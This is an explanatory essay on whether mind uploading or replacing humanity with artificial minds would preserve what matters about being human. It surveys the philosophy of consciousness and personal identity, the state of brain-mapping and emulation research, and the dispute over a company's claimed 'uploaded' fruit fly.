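# Would uploading people, or replacing humanity with artificial minds, preserve what matters about being human?

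## What would replacing humans involve, and what might be lost?

Mind uploading is a proposal to move or copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The most commonly proposed method is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and nobody knows whether it is possible. Roboticists, futurists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1980s because some of them hope it would let them escape death, while others think the person uploaded would die.

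Another proposal, often discussed alongside uploading, is to replace humanity with artificial minds that are not copies of anyone. These minds could inherit the planet and much of human knowledge, but no particular person would live on in them. Some writers today think such a replacement would be acceptable or even good, a view called successionism.

Uploading and replacement need different defences. Someone who recommends uploading has to show that the person survives the procedure. Artificial successors are not meant to continue anyone's life, so a defender of replacement has to show that a world without humans could still contain whatever made the human world worth having.

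The literature discusses uploading and replacement together. In *After Life* (1989), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented uploading as a remedy for being left behind by superintelligent machines. He thought long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to those machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. In The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), Charles Rubin, a critic of both, described the expected end of humanity as some mixture of people turning themselves into machines and people losing out to machines in competition.

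### Three ways to upload a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described three procedures, which differ mainly in what happens to the original brain.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. They load the record into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave over time. The process destroys the brain, but if everything works, the running model emulates it. Many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) described a version that starts with a brain frozen slightly before death and also records the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

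Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part while the brain keeps working. In the method Chalmers describes, a microscopic device attaches to a single neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. When the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the computation by radio to a computer outside the skull. It then moves on to other neurons and repeats the process until all have been replaced.

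Moravec imagined the same thing in larger steps, with the patient awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the exposed brain and writes a program that models that layer. Surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match. While the patient presses a button, the program's output overrides the tissue's, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the computer controls a new one. Comparing the signals and asking the patient would each reveal an error that changed what the brain does, but not a loss that left signals and reports exactly as they were.

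Nondestructive uploading copies a person and leaves the original alive. It requires a scanner that can record activity at single synapses, the junctions between neurons, without harming them. Kurzweil predicted in 2000 that within thirty years billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and collect this information. Chalmers, writing in 2010, did not expect sufficiently fine noninvasive imaging in the near future. He also considered a more remote possibility, reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent machine rebuilds a person from surviving records such as medical scans, videos, writings and the testimony of friends.

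### From *Mind Children* to Joy's doubts

Stories in which artificial beings replace their makers are older than computers. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), where a robot workforce destroys the humans who created it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the idea a technical form. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence.

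In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec welcomed the prospect of replacing humans. In the passages that The New Atlantis essay quotes, he foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and denied that this would be oblivion. He argued that a person might survive the change because their identity lies in the pattern and process in their head and body, not the machinery underneath: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly."

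Kurzweil made the same point by comparing the body to the pattern water makes as it rushes around a rock in a stream. The pattern lasts for hours or years even though the water changes every millisecond, just as a body keeps its pattern while its particles are replaced.

Both men supported their forecasts with estimates of computing power. Moravec estimated how much computing the retina's job requires, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got ten trillion instructions per second. Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signalling rate, and got twenty million billion calculations per second. This is about two thousand times Moravec's figure, though the units differ slightly. Kurzweil added that raw power would be necessary but not sufficient.

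Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an early doubter. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy distinguished two dreams of robotics, that intelligent machines would do human work and that people would download themselves into machines. He thought the first could easily lead to a robot species. He questioned whether people who downloaded themselves would still be "ourselves or even human", and thought it far more likely that they would lose their humanity.

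Joy's career trying to make software reliable had taught him that designers overrate their abilities. He thought people could scarcely manage or understand themselves, let alone design a replacement. That is a reason for caution about any project on this scale, but it does not show that an upload would lack anything in particular. When Joy put his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. They might, but people can also get used to a loss, so their getting used to the changes would not show that nothing had been lost.

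### Consciousness, survival and the value of humanity

Searle's objection was about consciousness. Joy's question adds two worries, that the result would not be *ourselves* and that it would not be *human*. An upload or a successor could fail on one of these three counts and pass on the others.

Consciousness in this debate means phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a given being, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Imagine an upload of a woman whose brother has just died. It tells the right stories about him, its voice breaks where hers would have, and it asks to be left alone, but it feels nothing. It has her memories, her jokes and her plans, so if survival were only a matter of memory and character, she would have survived. Chalmers doubts that this is enough. He writes that at best it would be "a sort of zombified existence",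 and that arguably she would not exist at all. Whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person are different questions, but without consciousness the person may not survive.

Whether such an unfeeling copy is possible depends on a dispute about what consciousness requires. The best possible computer copy would be a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original, whatever they are made of. For every neuron, the computer would have an element that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and likewise for smaller parts and other kinds of cell, as far as they matter. Chalmers points out that this assumes a computer can simulate what every neuron does. If it can't, no program can be a functional isomorph of a brain.

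Functionalism is the view that mental states, including conscious ones, depend on how a system is causally organised, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. Pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity fills this role. On this account, if a state of a silicon machine filled the same role, the machine would be in pain. A functionalist would likewise say that anything with the same functional organisation as the grieving woman also grieves.

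On the biological view, consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computer program lacks, so the isomorph could do everything she did and feel nothing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends a version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and a detailed emulation would at least be more like a brain than most software is. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, largely because of a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time.

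Even if the functionalists are right and the upload has a full inner life, it may not be you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact resemblance, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. The encyclopedia's entry on identity gives the example of two poodles, which have more in common than a poodle and a Great Dane. However alike the poodles become, they are still two dogs. Chalmers applies the distinction to himself by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious state. He would live if someone killed the twin, but if someone killed him, he would die, and the twin's survival would be at most some consolation.

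Nondestructive uploading would create a twin of this sort. Kurzweil was sympathetic to the pattern view, but he imagined someone copying his brain while he slept and then telling him that his old body was no longer necessary. He wrote that he would wish the copy well but still conclude that it was "not me, because I'm still here". A doubter can then ask why destroying the original should give the copy a better claim to be the same person. Chalmers says this is literally a matter of life or death for anyone considering destructive uploading. The question is less pressing if, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, numerical identity is not what matters in survival.

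The remaining loss concerns humanity as a whole. Suppose everyone now alive dies naturally and in comfort, and the successors who follow are conscious and happy. But they have no friendships, music or curiosity, and no interest in anything humans cared about. Someone who thinks only happiness counts will see no loss, but most other people will probably feel that something has gone, even if they find it hard to say what.

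Rubin argues in The New Atlantis essay that our successors might be this foreign to us. Love, curiosity and compassion are human characteristics, and beings who design themselves would decide which to keep. He writes that a lemur-like ancestor could hardly have imagined a good human life, and that we probably share far more with that animal than our machine descendants would with us. Both Rubin and the people he criticises are guessing about minds that do not exist.

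Uploading could lead to the same result more slowly. Moravec expected uploaded people to edit themselves, starting with their capacity for boredom and the size of their memories. Later they would trade memories and skills, until most of what each of them remembered had happened to someone else. After each change, there might be a conscious being with a fair claim to be the one that existed before it. But Moravec himself thought that after enough changes, the concepts of life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

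### Copying what nobody can list

A feature is essential if losing it would remove something that matters about being human, even if everything else remained. To carry every essential feature into a machine, one must either know which features are essential or copy everything. Nobody knows which they are, and Kurzweil concedes this when he asks whether an upload would have eternal life and answers that we must first determine what human life is.

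That leaves copying everything, which in practice means everything down to some level of detail. Kurzweil mentions a condemned prisoner who let scientists scan his brain and body in thin slices. The ten billion bytes of data show every bone, muscle and section of grey matter, but not the connections between neurons, which Kurzweil thought were part of the key to the man's individuality. A finer scan would capture those connections but still miss smaller details. Descriptions of the technology leave open which details to copy. Chalmers's technicians record neurons and other "relevant" components, and Kurzweil's list of things to scan ends with whatever other neural components are "relevant". Deciding what is relevant would require part of the missing list of what to preserve.

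Running an upload and looking for faults would reveal some losses, such as missing childhood memories, but it is a poor way to detect the losses at issue here. There is no "consciousness meter", as Chalmers puts it, and an isomorph that felt nothing would still say it felt fine. Examining the copy's qualities could not settle whether it is numerically the same person as the original, because a perfect twin would have the same qualities. Successors who had lost something of value also might not miss it.

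Refusing to upload could also be a mistake. The essay *killed by bad philosophy* imagines people in 2110 looking back on grandparents who refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded. In the story, scientists had already found that memory, skill and personality lie in the patterning of neural circuits, and the grandparents died because they could not accept that they were physical machines. If that is correct, people would die while others waited for a complete list of what is essential to a person. But the claim that the self lies in this patterning is itself a disputed answer to the question of what is essential. Rubin thinks it leaves out the body. A person's longings and duties at forty-five differ from those at sixteen partly because the body has aged, and he doubts that one can take away the aging body and keep the person.

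Preserving what matters about being human is harder for the builders of artificial successors than for someone uploading a particular brain. The uploader can hope to capture the essential features without identifying them, by copying the brain in finer and finer detail. Successors that are not copies of anyone will have human features only if somebody knew to include them, or by luck.

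## What would have to be copied from a brain, and how much can be copied today?

Nobody knows how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be to preserve everything that matters about the person. Researchers have mapped all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly's brain. They have also mapped about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a human's. They have not yet turned any of these maps into a working copy that does everything the animal did.

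### From brain tissue to a running model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model from the two.

Researchers record a brain's activity before mapping its structure, because recording needs a living brain and mapping destroys it. They make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope, or insert electrodes that pick up the cells' electrical signals. To map the structure, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

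To turn the map into a running simulation, modellers have to decide how each neuron and synapse responds to the signals it receives. In one of the simplest models, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the cell adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments or track its ion channels, the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves. The earlier recordings help set the numbers in these models. Modellers then connect the simulated brain to a simulated or robotic body, so that it receives the body's sensory signals and controls its movements. They can then check whether the simulation predicts recordings they didn't use to build it, and whether the body behaves as the animal did.

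Mapping is advancing faster than recording. Preserved tissue does not decay while a microscope scans it, so the main obstacles to mapping a whole human brain are money and storage. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the next step, a complete mouse map, would cost $100 million and take five years, given new ways of enlarging, colouring and tracing neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the same map would cost billions and take up to 17 years.

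Recording neural activity requires keeping the brain alive, which limits how much of it anyone can record. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, even the worm. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. Anyone uploading a human would therefore have to infer how most of the neurons behaved from how they look in dead tissue, which nobody can yet do reliably.

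### How much detail is enough?

The standard terms for this problem come from Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the inner workings that make it do so.

They put the difference in symbols. Suppose a system in state x(t) receives an input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces an output O by a rule g:

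x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. This stricter condition matters because nobody can test a copied person in every situation they might meet, and a copy that only matches past behaviour may react differently from the original to something new. A copy that works the same way as the original should still react as the original would.

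An emulation of a brain cannot meet even the looser definition exactly, because three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard might sometimes choose differently from the original, but only in ways that the original might also have chosen.

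All of this depends on the level of detail used to describe the system. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation has all the "relevant properties" of the original, and that it is crucial to determine which properties those are. This is usually easy for computers. A program that emulates an old games console copies the bits in the console's memory and the way the processor changes them. It leaves out the electronics, because engineers built the console so that only the bits would matter to the game. Nobody designed the brain to keep the properties that matter separate from its other physical details.

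A modeller could work at any of several levels. The highest is the contents of mental processes, such as beliefs and intentions, followed by networks of neurons, the electrical behaviour of single cells, the chemistry inside cells and individual molecules. Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), a blog with reading notes on the 2008 report, explains that low levels require huge quantities of simple information and a great deal of computing power, while high levels require much less computing but far more knowledge. For example, a modeller could simulate every molecule without knowing what a belief is, but would need to know that to model beliefs directly.

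Sandberg and Bostrom were looking for a level in between. A model at that level would account for everything below it that matters, and everything above it, including intelligence and consciousness, would emerge without anyone programming it in. The workshop's experts leaned towards a detailed model of the electrical behaviour of neurons. But as Pirates and Revolutionaries notes, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that no such level may exist. In that case, a model that left out the molecules would reproduce some of the neurons' behaviour incorrectly, however carefully it copied the neurons.

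The report's most hopeful claim is that people can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. A complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how they change would be enough. That is probably right if the list is complete, but deciding what to leave out requires knowing something about what each part does.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. They want researchers to gather every kind of data they can from individual worms, fish and flies, build models from it, and find out which details the models need. This would be progress, and it is hard to see how else to begin. It would show which details a worm needs to behave like a worm, but a person might depend on details that a worm can do without.

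### Forty years of the worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. White and colleagues published the first map of its connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens and pieced the map together from five worms. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. Researchers have since mapped around ten worms, but no one has yet faithfully emulated one.

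The main reason is that a map does not show how the neurons behave. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, models the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. But scientists have directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project fills the gaps with values from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it cannot yet follow a smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn from experience as the real animal does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that combines brain, body and surroundings, reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some basic use of its senses.

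Another approach is to train an artificial neural network on recordings of worm brains, without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their models could predict neural activity over about the next 20 seconds. Such a model is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it might become very accurate without anyone learning how the worm works.

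The worm has also provided the clearest evidence that a wiring map misses some of the signalling between neurons. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled in ways that the map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells with which they share no synapse. The worm's nervous system is the best mapped in the world, so there is little reason to expect a human connectome to capture all the signalling in a human brain.

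### Flies, mice and people

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (Preserving Hope, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*). That fly was female. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (*A connectomics milestone*). It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

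No one has mapped the complete connectome of any mammal. The MICrONS project's map of a mouse's visual cortex, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

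Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at a 120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had no human connectome to work from, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. There is therefore no reason to think the simulation had that researcher's memories or habits.

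### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks in search of food, stops to clean its antennae, then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioural accuracy.

The map showed which neurons connect, how many synapses each pair shares, and, by inference from the images, which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. Eon put this information into a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had published with colleagues in 2024. Every neuron in the model follows the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The model had already shown that wiring can reveal a good deal about function, because a simulated taste of sugar activated the neurons that make a fly feed.

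Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the modellers supplied most of the rest. The body, with its 87 joints, came from an X-ray scan of a different fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates selected sensory neurons according to what the body is touching or tasting, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of these steer and another sets the walking speed. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each affects the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. The visual system that lights up in the video has almost no effect on what the simulated fly does.

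The walking that made the video convincing did not come from the brain model. According to Preserving Hope, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and argues that a body with so many built-in skills could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by a network trained on real flies' movements.

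The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made the point with an experiment, which The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The worm brain walked the fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said that almost any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same, and that Eon had not published enough to show that its model did better. (The Transmitter says that Eon trained its connections by reinforcement learning, while Eon describes imitation and choices made by hand. The objection applies to both, because in neither case did the fly's own wiring have to produce the walk.)

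Other scientists were just as critical. The Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates said in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), techyes' copy of an article from The Verge, that Eon had not explained the 91% figure and that "the fly does not fly". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and one of Eon's own advisers, said in Mindplex Magazine's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon had not made a full copy of a fly and said he would rather call the result a digital twin or an embodied model.

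Andregg stood by his claim but said that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answers that by this standard any model built on a wiring map is a partial upload, including Shiu's before Eon gave it a body. That seems right. The agreement between Shiu's model and recordings from real flies also gives much better evidence than the video does that wiring carries information about behaviour.

The map of a male fly released in September 2026 includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Within days, people used it to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The model that plays Beat Saber, for instance, has learned only one song and barely uses its visual input.

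### What a wiring map leaves out

Some of what these models lack is missing because the modellers wanted something simple enough to run. Much of it is missing because an electron microscope does not show it, or shows it poorly:

- How strong each synapse is. The number of synapses between two neurons is a rough guide, but the effect of each one also depends on its receptors, which the images do not identify.
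- The molecular state of each cell, including which ion channels it has and where. This affects how easily the neuron fires.
- Neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond. Worms alone have over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act within seconds or over hours.
- What glia do. These are the brain's other cells, and scientists do not know how much of their activity a faithful emulation would need.
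- Hormones, and with them the condition of the body. A hungry fly and one that has just eaten react differently to the same sugar.
- The rules by which experience changes the connections. Eon's fly has none, so it cannot form long-term memories.

Nobody knows how many of these an upload would need. Some may affect behaviour only slightly, and a modeller might be able to replace others with a few average values. But the last omission shows that a single missing item could matter a great deal. Suppose an emulation of a man had his wiring exactly right but could not change it. He might recognise his daughter and talk about her childhood, then have no memory of the conversation an hour later. A short test could easily miss this, because it would end before he had time to forget.

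Missing details are also harder to fill in for an individual than for a species. If researchers cannot measure a receptor in one fly, they can often measure it in others and use the average, which may be good enough for studying flies. But even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, and a person's differences from the average are a large part of what an upload is meant to preserve.

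### Would any body do?

Eon gave its fly a body modelled on another fly, and an uploaded person might likewise get a standard one. There is a fair case that this would be enough. Someone who uploads presumably cares more about keeping their thoughts, memories and feelings than their gait. People who lose a limb, become paralysed or receive a heart transplant remain recognisably themselves. Carboncopies, which criticises Eon, accepts that it might be fine for an upload to steer a body that handles the details of walking.

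In the article that techyes copied, the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that the rest of a fly's biology, not just its brain, is important to its behaviour, so Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind and thereby some of the fly. Rubin makes a similar point about the aging body.

The examples of injury and transplant don't settle this, because a paralysed woman still has a stomach, a heartbeat and glands that release hormones into her blood, all of which still affect her brain. No one has ever lived without all these influences, so we don't know what a human mind would be like if they stopped. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore say that the link between an emulation and its body must carry hormones and other signalling molecules as well as light and sound.

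A generic body would probably be enough if it sent the brain the same signals as the old body. This would make the task more manageable, because a simulated gland would only have to reproduce the real gland's signals to the brain, not everything else it does. But the designers would have to know which signals matter. They might include hunger and tiredness but leave out a signal that people notice only when it is missing.

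### Is memory in the structure?

Destructive uploading starts from a dead, preserved brain, so it could not work if memories depended on activity that stops at death. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on it. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's overall electrical activity ceases, and the patients still have their memories afterwards. Those memories must be stored in something that survives the loss of that activity.

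In *What is memory?* (2016), Poo and colleagues claimed there was a clear consensus that the physical basis of memory is particular groups of synapses. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman agreed that most studies supported a role for synapses but thought the evidence was not yet conclusive.

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Of these, 33 were experts on memory traces, and the rest were drawn from a large conference on computational neuroscience. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details.

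Fewer respondents thought the memories could be read back. Only 45.6% thought science could in principle recover at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% thought it could not. Many thought this would also require recordings of changing brain activity or information about the animal's experiences. Most said that recovering a memory from a snapshot would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. An electron-microscope connectome contains very little of that information.

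One existing method preserves a brain by fixing it with chemicals and then storing it at low temperature. The surveyed neuroscientists also estimated how likely a brain preserved this way would be to keep enough information to decode at least some memories, supposing the method worked perfectly. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the median falls between two groups and is not a typical answer. The median was similar for whether a preserved brain could in theory yield a working emulation.

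Only 12% of the invited experts and 7% of the others invited took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. One author works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death. Still, an advocate of brain preservation would have wanted more optimistic results. The median forecast for the first human emulation was around 2125, while Asimov Press finds it plausible that its readers will live to see one.

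The survey's questions also set a low bar, since a brain would count as a success if one could recover a single password from it. The survey did not ask about the things someone considering uploading would want to know, such as whether the scan would preserve her memories of her marriage, her skill at her trade and her sense of humour.

### Copying a person from their words

If a person could be copied from what they say and write, that would be much easier than copying their brain. A language model trained on someone's letters, messages or interviews can produce new sentences in their style. Chalmers's reconstructive uploading would rely on such evidence.

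Zanichelli and colleagues explain simulation with the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. An interview has the same limitation, although a good interviewer can ask about what the diary leaves out.

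People can also easily overestimate how much of the individual such a model has captured. Suppose a model of a retired nurse correctly predicts her answers to 80 questions out of 100, but a model given only her age, country and former job gets 75 right. Most of the 80 correct answers would then reflect what she has in common with similar people. A fair test would concentrate on the questions where she differs from them. It would also ask her the same questions twice, some weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answer, and a copy should not have to match her answers more closely than she matches them herself.

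A high score on that test would be evidence that the model had learned something particular to her, but only about her answers. The model might predict that she would refuse to move in with her son without containing anything like her reasons for refusing. If her circumstances changed in a way that her records never mentioned, such a model could base its predictions only on other people's reasons.

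## Could a computer copy of a brain be conscious at all?

If a computer ran a perfect emulation of a woman's brain, including its hormones and changing synapses, the emulation would talk, remember and plan as she would have done. Functionalists expect it to be conscious. Their opponents think it might feel nothing, however detailed it is, because consciousness depends on something about a brain that no program has. These opponents disagree about what that something is.

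### Why silicon might be enough

Chalmers points out that nobody can explain how a silicon computer could be conscious, but nobody can explain how a mass of neurons could be either. He thinks we understand the two equally poorly. Yet neurons do produce consciousness, so our failure to see how silicon could is poor evidence that it can't. Chalmers knows of no principled difference that would let only neurons produce consciousness, so he thinks we should assume that both can. He then tries to strengthen this assumption with his thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time.

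In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth observes that every being we know to be conscious is alive, and he takes this to suggest that the biological view is no more speculative than functionalism. That is fair, but the observation alone gives the biological view little support. Every such being also evolved on Earth, and few people think consciousness requires that. We would need some reason to think that being alive contributes to consciousness.

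Functionalism alone would not guarantee that the woman's emulation is conscious on an ordinary computer. Computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, would also have to be true. In the standard sense, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, a computation is a series of steps in which a machine changes symbols according to fixed rules. The order of the steps matters, but not how long they take. A computer could run the emulation at a hundredth of the woman's speed, or pause it mid-sentence for a weekend, and still carry out the same computation.

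Seth doubts that everything important in a brain fits this description. Electric fields vary continuously, signals depend on exact timing, and some chemicals drift freely through the tissue. A computer can approximate all of this, but if consciousness depends on the processes themselves, an approximation might reproduce the brain's behaviour without the experience.

### Wet simulations

Sceptics often point out that a simulated storm does not make the computer wet, and conclude that a simulated brain would not make it conscious. Chalmers replies that simulation preserves properties that depend only on how a thing's parts affect one another, but not those that depend on what the thing is made of, such as wetness. A simulated computer, for example, really is a computer. He calls the preserved properties "organisational invariants" and argues that consciousness is one of them.

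In making the comparison with rain, the sceptic therefore assumes that consciousness is like wetness, which is what the sceptic needs to show. Chalmers would be making the opposite assumption in his comparison with computers if he had no other argument.

When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Block on his podcast, Mindscape, in January 2026, he objected that a simulated person standing in the simulated storm would say she was getting wet. Seth answers this kind of objection by saying that a simulated person can feel wet only if computation is enough for feeling, which is the point in dispute. Kanai and Ma (2026) argue more narrowly, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, that simulated water has some of water's effects inside the simulation, such as making a virtual body float and dissolving virtual salt, although it does not wet the machine. The question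 is then which effects matter for consciousness.

Block, who thinks "simulation" is the wrong word for the problem, asks whether a machine that carries out the computations in a process thereby has the process itself. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason. But a computer can carry out the computations for a liquid freezing into a crystal without anything freezing. Block says we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. The woman's emulation might really reason about her brother's death but feel no grief.

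### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument is that running a program cannot be enough for a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back symbols that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would, but he understands none of it. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either. The argument is about understanding, but sceptics apply the same reasoning to consciousness.

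One common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outside the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This doesn't fully answer the reply, because the rules in his head might support a second mind that understood Chinese and whose thoughts he could not access. A second mind sounds strange, but the scenario is already strange, since it requires a man to memorise enough rules to hold any conversation in a language he doesn't know.

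In the robot reply, the program runs in a machine with cameras and limbs, so its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach him as more symbols, and he wouldn't know what they showed.

The reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that matters most for uploading is the brain simulator reply. In this reply, the program imitates, one by one, the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is very close to an upload. Searle responded by replacing the rulebook with a network of water pipes, in which each valve stands for a synapse, and having the man open and close the valves as the program directs. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He argued that such a program would copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

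People may be bad at imagining a system this large. A man turning one valve a second would need about 2,700 years to turn one for each neuron in a human brain. A brain can also understand Chinese even though none of its neurons does. Searle's argument still shows that good answers don't prove understanding. Kanai and Ma accept this, and also that following rules is not enough by itself. But they think that if the whole room had the same internal causal organisation as a Chinese speaker, Searle would have to say what else was missing.

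### What living tissue might add

Searle argued that brains produce minds through their biological powers. Seth uses Searle's term, biological naturalism, for the claim that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He allows that a machine could be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense, even if it were not carbon-based.

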